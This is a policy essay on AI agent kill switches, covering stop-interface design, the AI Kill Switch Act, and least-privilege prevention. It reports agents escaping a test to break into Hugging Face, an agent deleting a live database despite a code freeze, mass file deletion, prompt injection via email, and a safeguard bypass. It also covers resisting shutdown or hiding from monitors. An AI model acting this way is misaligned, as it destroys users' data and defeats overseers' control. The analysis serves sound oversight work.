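The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends that each company have internal controls, an internal team to oversee them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee, but contains nothing about halting an AI system. Trump called the accord "morally binding". An executive order from June set up a voluntary scheme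 for giving the government access to new models before their wider release, and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. But a week after that order, the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5.

California's AI Transparency Act has the only binding stop requirement that Perez found in the United States, and it concerns labelling. If a licensee alters a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out and the licensee must stop using the system, but other licensees' copies can keep running. The provision shows that an American legislature can write a stop duty with a deadline and a named responsible party.

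State laws on companion chatbots require the operator to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end the conversation. The PAUSE Act, a Californian bill that did not pass, would have stopped a chatbot from responding after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. Broader shutdown duties have not become law either. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the AI Kill Switch Act is still before Congress.

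### Standards and company policies

The clearest voluntary guidance on stopping an AI system is in the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for organisations to have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and to assign responsibility for those mechanisms. Few of the binding laws cover both. However, the item sets no time limit or test.

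ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is weaker. Its guidance mentions plans for returning to an earlier version and for turning features off, and suggests telling users how to override the system. These are measures for the organisation to consider, so a company could conform to the standard while running an agent it had no way to stop.

The leading developers' safety policies are mainly about whether to build or release a model. Perez read these versions:

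- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026), commits the company to delaying development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios about its competitors.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026), makes the company withhold a model from release if the remaining risk is unacceptable.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), commits it to halting further development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

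None of them commits the company to being able to stop a running model. Even a halt to development can be limited. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued.

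The companies can probably do more than these documents describe, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 and OpenAI's 30-minute pause procedure suggest. But a company can change or drop an internal procedure without breaking any published commitment, and outsiders have little basis for holding it accountable.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) deals more directly with systems in use. Developers must make sure that the people overseeing a system can understand when and how to interrupt it. They must also describe how to return to an earlier version or turn features off, and how long each change takes to reach every place where the system runs. It would be valuable to include that time in any stop requirement, so that the person ordering a stop knows how long the system may keep acting. The standard assumes that a way to interrupt the system exists, but does not require anyone to build one.

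According to Wang, Microsoft proposed rules for its models in September 2026 that would require its systems to remain open to human interruption and shutdown. A rule about how a model should behave does not settle what happens if the model breaks it, or whether the agent program around the model has its own stop control.

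## The case for a standard stop interface on every deployed agent

People who want a stop interface on every AI agent start from the fairly uncontroversial idea that whoever sets an agent to work should be able to interrupt it. Bengio and colleagues call this "interruptibility" and make it the eighth of their ten principles for managing agents. They ask developers to build the controls, including a way to redirect an agent partway through a task so that correcting it doesn't mean abandoning the task. Deployers set thresholds for using the controls, based on their own operations and tolerance for risk, and respond in proportion to what has gone wrong.

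Whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs is responsible for reversing the agent's effects. This may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. For the stock-ordering agent, the shop or its cloud host is responsible for restoring the half-updated price list, but not for reversing an order that a supplier has already accepted, because neither controls the supplier's systems.

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* similarly held, according to Bengio and colleagues' summary, that an agent's architecture should make it incapable of blocking a user's attempt to shut it down. Huawei's security policy for its HarmonyOS operating system is more concrete and forbids an agent from disabling a device's "back" key or the function that ends a program. China's standards committee TC260 calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" on highly autonomous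 systems. IBM's version is a "containment ladder", which starts by limiting the rate of tool calls and ends with a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover.

None of this is a call for a universal legal duty. Bengio and colleagues interpret the existing frameworks as calling for human control that matches a system's autonomy and risk, and they describe the Singapore Consensus as a research agenda, "not a policy document". Turning the principle into a law for every agent requires a further argument for why each company's own controls are not enough.

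### Why one interface and not many

Some of that argument comes from engineers at Huawei, Cisco, China Mobile and Telefónica, who have to keep communications networks running. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators stop a misbehaving agent today. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the internet's protocols.

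Operators mostly stop agents with tools from ordinary computing, such as ending the process or revoking a key. These tools can be effective, but ending the process saves none of the agent's work, leaves no record of what it was doing and cannot block only one type of action. Some agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) have finer controls. LangGraph, for example, can pause an agent until a human replies, but the pause is part of the developer's code, and nobody outside the framework can trigger it. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents lack a standard interface through which an authorised outsider can signal an intervention and get a guaranteed response.

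A standard stop interface would matter most when the person responding did not build the agent. Suppose a shop's agent starts placing duplicate orders on a Sunday, and the only person available is a contractor who maintains the shop's computers. If the agent has its own non-standard stop control, the contractor must first find out which framework it uses, where it runs and which credentials it holds. An emergency-stop button that follows ISO 13850 works the same way on any manufacturer's machine, so someone who has never seen the machine can still stop it.

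Agents also call other firms' agents. If ten shops each deal with the agents of ten suppliers, private arrangements for stopping a task could require a hundred separate connections. With a common interface, each of the twenty firms builds it once, and the reduction in work grows with the number of firms.

The remaining advantage is commercial. Today a vendor can truthfully advertise a "kill switch" that only closes the chat window. With a standard interface, a buyer can require a common stop command in a contract without knowing how the product works inside, and a laboratory can run the same test on every product.

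The best reason to require a stop interface on every agent, not just the powerful ones, is that an agent's capacity for damage depends heavily on its credentials. A weak model with access to a company's payment account can do more harm than a strong one that can only read weather data. Exempting small agents would also leave gaps wherever a large agent delegates work to a small one. However, a hobbyist's agent that sorts holiday photographs would gain almost nothing from a formal stop interface. Machinery law exempts cases where a stop would not reduce the risk, and a similar exemption for agents would remove the most pointless requirements without much loss. Most other small developers would probably get the interface from their framework, if the framework's makers built it in.

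### What the interface would contain

Five commands would cover most of what the principle requires.

| Command | Effect on the agent | What the sender gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Status | None | Current tasks, sub-agents and jobs running at other firms |
| Throttle | Limits actions or spending per hour | The limit now in force |
| Pause | Starts no new actions but keeps its work | The point each task has reached |
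| Stop | Ends its work and loses its access | What has halted, what has not and what is still open |
| Resume | Starts again, with stated permissions | Which tasks have restarted |

Every command needs proof of who sent it, because anyone who could forge a stop could temporarily shut down a business. It also needs a scope: one task, one session, the agent, or the agent and all its sub-agents. The widest scope is the hardest to carry out. According to a draft posted with the IETF, OAuth, the usual system for giving software limited access to an account, revokes one token at a time. But an agent can create sub-agents and pass its permissions on to them. A stop would therefore have to prevent the agent from creating new sub-agents before shutting down the existing ones. Otherwise, new ones could appear as fast as the operator shuts the old ones down.

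With a deadline, the sender knows when to try something else. Thirty seconds might suit a purchasing agent, but a share-trading agent would need a much shorter deadline. The interface should acknowledge the command on receipt, report the result separately, and log each step.

Resuming a stopped agent should require a separate command and, ideally, someone's explicit approval. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to verify and strengthen an agent's containment before letting it continue. If a stop expired automatically after ten minutes, the agent could resume before developers had done this.

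### One command, from sender to confirmed halt

The word "stopped" can describe several different events, and confusing them is dangerous because evidence that one has happened does not establish that the next has. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026), another IETF draft, separates them: somebody decides to stop the agent, a system issues the command, the command leaves the sender's control, the component able to enforce it receives it, that component applies or refuses it, and somebody observes the effect.

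For example, at 14:02 on Sunday the contractor sees forty orders for the same printer paper and sends a stop command to the agent and all its sub-agents, with a deadline of 30 seconds. Her console gives the command a unique number, adds a digital fingerprint of its contents and logs that it was sent. A message queue replies "accepted". Under Abak's rules, this reply shows only that the queue has the command, so the console must not report the command as delivered.

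A second later, the command reaches the service that holds the agent's credentials. The service checks that the contractor is authorized to stop this agent, compares the number and fingerprint, and acknowledges receipt. It then blocks new tool calls, revokes the credentials and signals the servers running the agent program and its three sub-agents to shut them down.

Abak requires an enforcement report to distinguish at least four outcomes. "Applied" means the component reports that it carried out the command, and "refused" means it deliberately did not. "No effect" means it processed the command but nothing changed, perhaps because a task had already finished. "Unknown" means the outcome cannot be determined. In the shop's case, the service reports "applied" for the agent and two sub-agents, and "unknown" for the third, whose server has not answered.

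At 14:02:30 the deadline passes, and the console records that no confirmation arrived for the third sub-agent. The sub-agent may still be running, or it may have stopped and the reply was lost or the server's clock is wrong. Abak forbids treating a missing confirmation as success, so the contractor knows which sub-agent she still has to deal with. She asks the hosting company to disconnect the server.

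Even four "applied" reports would all come from the system itself. To confirm the stop independently, someone outside the control of the sender and the enforcing component must check a specific fact over a specific period, for example that the suppliers received no new orders from the shop between 14:03 and 14:10. This check takes longer than the stop, but it is the only step that would reveal a forgotten set of credentials.

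Abak deliberately leaves the meaning of "stop" to others. Two companies could both report "applied" even if one ended its agent immediately and the other let it finish the day's orders. A common interface would have to define the commands as well as the evidence that they were carried out.

### What agents' own protocols allow

Agents already exchange cancellation messages, mostly through two protocols, and under both the receiver can decline to stop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent program to tools such as a supplier's price database. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give a task to another, often at a different company.

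Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) sets out the current MCP rules, which date from 28 July. A server that receives a cancellation should stop processing the request, but it may ignore the message if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. The server sends no acknowledgement, and the client should ignore any result that arrives afterwards, so the client cannot tell a halted job from one that is still running. Over a web connection, the server must treat a dropped connection as a cancellation, which is closer to fail-safe design.

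Longer jobs fall under a separate extension, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. The server must acknowledge a cancellation, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement, and may run to completion. Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams* documents the earlier version, under which a receiver had to mark the task "cancelled" but only had to attempt to stop it. A job could apparently keep running under that label. The newer rule looks weaker, but it makes the reported status more accurate.

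The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes cancelling a task a core operation but includes an error message for tasks that cannot be cancelled. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its version of the protocol, tells developers to expect no further updates on a cancelled task "if supported". The agent may keep working after the updates stop, and the caller has little way to check because A2A agents need not reveal their plans or tools to each other.

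Other interfaces are similar. The Agent Client Protocol (2026) has an optional cancellation message. According to Anduril's *Cancel task*, an agent that has already received a task through the defence company's developer interface decides whether to cancel it. If the agent refuses, it must explain why, which MCP does not require.

This leniency is reasonable because a server halfway through a transfer between two accounts may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. These messages are also meant for a client that no longer needs a result, and MCP lets a client cancel only its own requests. The contractor on Sunday made none of the agent's requests, so she could not use MCP to cancel them.

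Changing "should" to "must" in these protocols would therefore not be enough. An emergency stop command also has to work for an authorised person who did not start the job. If the receiver cannot safely abandon a step, it should report this, finish the step and start nothing else.

### Drafts, government guidance and a product

The IETF drafts have no official standing. An Internet-Draft expires within six months unless its author renews it, and each one carries a warning against citing it as anything but "work in progress". Wu and colleagues, Abak, and Larsson (2026) all wrote individual drafts. No IETF working group has adopted Larsson's *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)*, according to its first page. *AIGCSEP* (Howlett, 2026) proposes an emergency stop for authorised parties within their own jurisdiction, but leaves open how governments would connect their authority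 to it.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) offers a more detailed proposal. A controller outside the agent freezes the agent's work when, for example, a policy requires human judgement or the budget runs out. The controller then contacts a list of designated people in order. They can approve the action, redirect the agent or terminate the session. If nobody answers, the controller suspends or ends the session. This fallback is well developed, but the controller has to start the process, so it is of little use to somebody who notices a problem that the controller has missed.

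NIST is the obvious American body to write a standard. Its February 2026 announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, sets out plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, but doesn't mention stopping agents. Some of the work would still help, since a stop interface has to establish who is giving the order and which agent is receiving it. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on these questions of identity and authorisation.

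NIST has also begun to look at incidents. More than 400 people attended a workshop in May, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updated response guidelines and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.) The October practices cover shutting down unwanted activity, but they are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so the shop would fall outside their main audience.

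A commercial product comes closer to providing the full list of functions. MuleSoft describes its Agent Kill Switch as having a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop, which cuts off traffic to the agent at once. Staff can trigger it from a console, from chat applications such as Slack or through an API. Each use creates a log entry that records who acted and what the stop affected, and the entries are chained together to reveal later tampering. A "Restore" command undoes the stop. These features were not yet generally available when MuleSoft announced them.

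MuleSoft says that Restore returns an agent to its exact earlier state with "no manual data repairs required". That may be true of the agent's own records, but it can't be true in general of its surroundings, where prices may have changed and a supplier may have cancelled an order during the stop. The larger limitation is that the product is part of MuleSoft's gateway. A supplier that uses another company's tools would need a different switch, and the contractor would need to know how to use both. Still, the product shows that most of the specification is ordinary engineering.

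### Would a standard come too early?

The most serious objection is that agents are changing too fast for anyone to standardise their controls. A poor design could become compulsory, and firms would have to maintain it long after better ones were available.

Recent history gives this objection considerable support. A2A renamed its main methods and task states between version 0.3, in July 2025, and version 1.0, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Requests that omit the version number are still treated as version 0.3. MCP introduced tasks as an experimental feature in November 2025, then moved them out of the core protocol to give the feature "time to incubate and evolve", in the words of the Model Context Protocol's proposal. A law that copied MCP's cancellation rule in December 2025 would have been out of date by August 2026.

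Supporters of a standard can reply that the law can require certain functions without choosing a protocol. It can require that, within a set time of receiving an authenticated command, the agent starts no new actions and the sender gets a report of what has and has not halted. The EU's rule on kill functionality in trading already works this way. For network agents, Wu and colleagues likewise propose agreeing on the functions first and choosing a protocol afterwards.

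This addresses the worry about frozen designs but loses some of the benefits of a common interface. Every company could meet such a rule with its own console, and the contractor would be no better off on Sunday. The buyer could still demand a result and the laboratory could still test for it, but the laboratory would need a separate connection for each product.

A reasonable compromise is to standardize what the commands and replies mean and how to find the interface, but leave the message format open. Abak takes this approach to outcomes by letting a protocol keep its own terms if each translates into one of the four results without losing information. These meanings should last longer than method names, since "the agent has started no new actions" will still make sense after the next version of A2A. A2A agents already publish a "card" that lists the addresses where other programs can reach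 them, and the same card could include a stop address.

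## The case for a duty on the largest developers and a government power to order a stop

A standard stop interface leaves the decision to stop with whoever runs the agent. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 in the US Congress, would require a few very large companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it in an emergency.

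Starting with the largest developers is practical because most agents, though run by many different businesses, depend on models from a few developers. When one of those developers stops answering queries, every agent that relies on its model stops receiving new instructions. A regulator can also inspect a few developers, but it could hardly inspect every business that uses an agent.

The argument for a government power to order a stop is that a company may be a poor judge of when to stop. A developer loses money and customers as soon as it shuts down a model, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The government may also have intelligence about an attack that the company lacks.

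*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives that break-in and the June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the sponsors' reasons for acting. Campaign groups that endorsed the bill include the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the AI Policy Network. Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will be able to sell them into higher-stakes markets. The announcement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed shutdown capability, but this doesn't show support for a federal power to use it.

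By 19 October, twelve members had joined Lieu as cosponsors, two of them Republicans. The House had not held a recorded vote on the bill by then. It was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, so he should be well placed to reintroduce it.

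### Who would have to comply

The text that Lieu posted covers companies that meet three conditions. The company must operate an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system. It must offer the technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. It must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Companies that operate or supply the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

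The revenue test could miss some of the most capable models. A startup might release one and stay outside the law until the year after its revenue met the test. Read literally, the test might even miss a large company's newest model, since Fable 5, released in June 2026, earned nothing in 2025. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could fix this by regulation. It would write the detailed rules on coverage, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), and would have to update them every year.

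Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would also have to require each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce output;
- cut off users' access;
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down" or specify what it requires beyond stopping inference. Lieu's announcement lists throttling among the required abilities, but under the House text the Secretary would only have to consider requiring it. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might have to build the control before seeing any guidance.

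### What would count as an emergency

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
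- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Examples of a loss of control include ignoring instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without authorisation, and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The definition sets no minimum level of harm. This makes sense for an emergency power, because waiting for ten deaths would defeat much of its purpose, but it makes the definition very broad. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April and then wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given. If a covered model powered that agent, the deletion could well count as a loss of control.

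In another respect, the definition is narrow. It excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or during "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and an unreleased model isn't yet on offer to anyone. The bill might therefore not have covered one of the two incidents that its sponsors cite.

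### What an order would do

Before ordering a stop, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system operated), tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. Preserving the weights would let investigators run the same model again to find out what went wrong.

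The department would have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, rather than rely on the company's confirmation alone. It would also have to report to Congress on the reasons for the order.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A mistaken order could easily last a week unless the court stepped in sooner.

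DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the scheme would depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Officials would have no switch of their own and would rely on fines and court action to make companies comply. A company could owe up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, 25 days of noncompliance would cost $500 million, which equals the annual revenue at which the law would begin to cover a company. A company that corrected a minor violation or technical defect within 30 days would owe nothing.

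### California's definition of a full shutdown

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, defined a shutdown more precisely. It would have applied mainly to models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant halting the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, so far as the developer controlled them. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

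SB 1047's duty began before training, so it would have covered a model still in testing, which the federal bill might not cover. SB 1047 also required developers to describe in advance the conditions for a full shutdown. It gave no official an emergency power like the Secretary's, so the state's attorney general would have had to ask a court to intervene.

SB 1047 required developers to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The federal bill requires the Secretary to consider the same risk when writing the general rules, but not when issuing emergency orders, where it would matter most. Those orders must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill's requirements for them don't mention the damage a stop could do.

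A British amendment reported in May 2026 proposed a last-resort power over AI workloads, the computing jobs that train or run AI systems. Such a power could in principle work on a system whose developer refused to cooperate.

### The June withdrawal as a test case

The US government has already forced a frontier model offline without a kill-switch law. Anthropic received an export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the models' release, and it took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred access by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all users because it could not check their nationality.

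Anthropic later traced the government's concern to a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep the technique from attackers.

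Anthropic also objected more broadly that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so a rule that one narrow bypass justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. This is a good argument against treating every bypass as an emergency. A more useful test would measure how much harm the bypass makes possible. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

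Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

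The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's published promises include earlier access for government testers and quick notification of significant bypasses. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was unclear which changes satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals, the subject of the original order.

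Lieu argues that the episode proves his point, because Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". He is right about the instrument, but his own bill probably would not have authorised the June order either. Nobody had shown deaths or economic damage, and the model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything. A person had used prompts to get past its safeguards, which is misuse and does not fit well with the bill's idea of a loss of control.

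### How the 737 MAX returned to service

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes in less than five months had killed 346 people. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. Airlines could get special permits to fly empty planes to storage or repair. These provisions made the order closer to a controlled stop than Anthropic's directive was.

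The FAA worked out the conditions for return in the months after the grounding order, which did not list them. It published proposed changes for public comment in August 2020 and lifted the order that November. Airlines could then check each plane against a list of requirements. Before a plane could carry passengers again, its airline had to install new flight-control software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors that had sent false readings to the old software, and make a test flight. Pilots also needed new training.

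Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no test for lifting them. A company could fix the fault and still have to wait for the Secretary to lift the order. An amendment could require every order to state what the company must show before it resumes service, even if that requirement is provisional at first.

Those conditions would be harder to write for AI. The FAA could point to specific software and sensors, but there is no agreed test to show that a model has stopped pursuing unintended goals. Time also matters more. The 737 MAX was still useful after 20 months on the ground, whereas a frontier model would probably be obsolete by then.

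### Could a government abuse the power?

Charles (2026) warns in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a Whim". That is overstated, since the Secretary would need a covered incident, would have to report to Congress and could be challenged in court, but the worry is reasonable. An official who can shut down a company's main product can use the threat to extract other concessions, and the broad definition of a loss of control would make a pretext fairly easy to find. The Secretary must consult other officials but doesn't need their agreement. The bill also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might struggle to judge whether an order was justified.

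Lieu replies that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". The events of June considerably support his argument, because the government shut down two models with fewer procedural safeguards than his bill would provide. His argument would be stronger if the bill made its own procedure the only one available, but the bill would not prevent the government from using export controls again.

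### Customers who depend on the model

An order could also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises concerns about disruption to businesses that rely on the affected models. In June, Anthropic's customers could at least switch to its older models, which the directive did not cover. An order against a whole family of models would remove that option.

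The sponsors answer that the response is graduated. Lieu describes it as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill's text is weaker than that, because it requires a proportionate response but doesn't oblige the Secretary to try a milder one first or find it inadequate. When writing the rules, the Secretary has to consider moving customers to a backup, but no customer could appeal against an order. Adding Lieu's sentence to the bill would resolve much of this objection.

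### Smaller firms and agents built on other companies' models

Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, points out in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the bill goes further than many state proposals because it covers companies that build products on frontier models as well as the models' developers. But she expects few companies to reach the $500 million threshold.

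For the stock-ordering agent, this would probably exempt both the shop and the small software firm that sold it the agent, leaving only the model's developer with a duty. The developer could suspend the software firm's account, but that would cut off the firm's other customers too. The agent program would also keep its credentials and any orders already in its queue. If the agent was set up to switch to another company's model when the first became unavailable, it might not stop at all.

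The shop's owner would gain no right to demand a stop either. Bhargava reports that some companies are already writing kill-switch clauses into their contracts with AI vendors, but a small shop has little power to bargain for one.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law focused on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The federal bill's sponsors want to prevent catastrophic harm, and the bill requires CISA to consider whether compliance would unduly burden small businesses. That burden is a fair reason to exempt small businesses, but the exemption offers little protection if a cheap model with access to a payment system causes the damage.

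Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a larger gap. Lieu concedes in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill doesn't cover them as written. He calls them "a difficult problem" because users can change a model however they like once they have it. He has left open including them in an alert system later.

States could cover some of the smaller firms that the bill leaves out, if Congress lets them. Lieu says he would reject a federal law that set a ceiling on state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

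## The case for prevention before stop buttons

Critics of a mandate centred on stopping agents think it would act too late, because a standard stop interface and a federal shutdown order both take effect only after an agent has started doing harm and somebody has noticed. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. If it deleted them at a steady rate, about 14,000 would already have been gone by the time a stop took effect at 30 seconds. Requiring the agent to get approval before deleting anything could have prevented all of the deletions.

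On this view, rules should limit in advance what an agent can reach, with an emergency stop as the backup. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) says more bluntly that "the kill switch is dead" but containment is not.

### Excessive agency

The most developed version of the argument comes from computer security. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) lists excessive agency among the main risks in applications built on language models. Its entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, defines this as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction. The model may have invented something, or an attacker may have hidden instructions in an email that the agent reads, a trick known as prompt injection.

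The main strength of prevention is that it works whatever the cause of the failure. An agent that has no means of deleting records cannot delete them for any reason, including reasons nobody has thought of, whereas a stop depends on someone recognising that something is wrong.

OWASP traces the vulnerability to three causes:

- Excessive functionality: a tool does more than the task needs, such as a document reader that can also delete documents.
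- Excessive permissions: the account behind a tool has too much access, such as a login for reading a database that can also change it.
- Excessive autonomy: the program carries out high-impact actions without anyone confirming them.

One of its examples is an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. A malicious message tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. Any one of three limits would block the attack: a tool that can only read mail, a login limited to reading, or a rule that the user must press "send". A stop would have to take effect between the search and the forwarding.

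Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This was the first edition to weigh experts' rankings against a large body of incident data. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk where the experts' rankings and the incident data agree most clearly.

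### Four limits and what they prevent

Narrow permissions follow the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires. The stock-ordering agent has to read the inventory and place orders with known suppliers, but it doesn't need to delete the inventory or open the payroll. OWASP recommends that the database or the supplier's system enforce these limits by checking every request against a policy. A database account without deletion rights can't delete records even if the model ignores a prompt telling it not to. OWASP also warns against open-ended tools. An agent that needs to save a file should get a tool that writes files, not one that can run any command.

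Short-lived credentials limit how long access lasts. If a token expires after 15 minutes, a copy left on a laptop in the morning is useless by lunchtime. Expiry doesn't prevent misuse within those 15 minutes, but the operator can use it as a slow stop by refusing to renew the token.

A spending limit caps a loss even if nobody notices the loss. Suppose the forty duplicate orders for printer paper cost $80 each, or $3,200 in all. If the shop's bank enforces a limit of $500 a day, six orders go through and the seventh fails. OWASP treats limits on the rate of actions as a way to reduce damage rather than prevent it, because some bad actions still succeed, and the same is true of a spending limit.

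Approval gates hold an action until a person confirms it. They suit actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as paying a new supplier or deleting a customer's records. The gate has to be in the software that performs the action. For an agent that writes social media posts, OWASP would put the approval step inside the function that publishes them, so that the model cannot bypass it.

### Three deletions

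In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems, was also in force. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrote that it had destroyed months of work in seconds.

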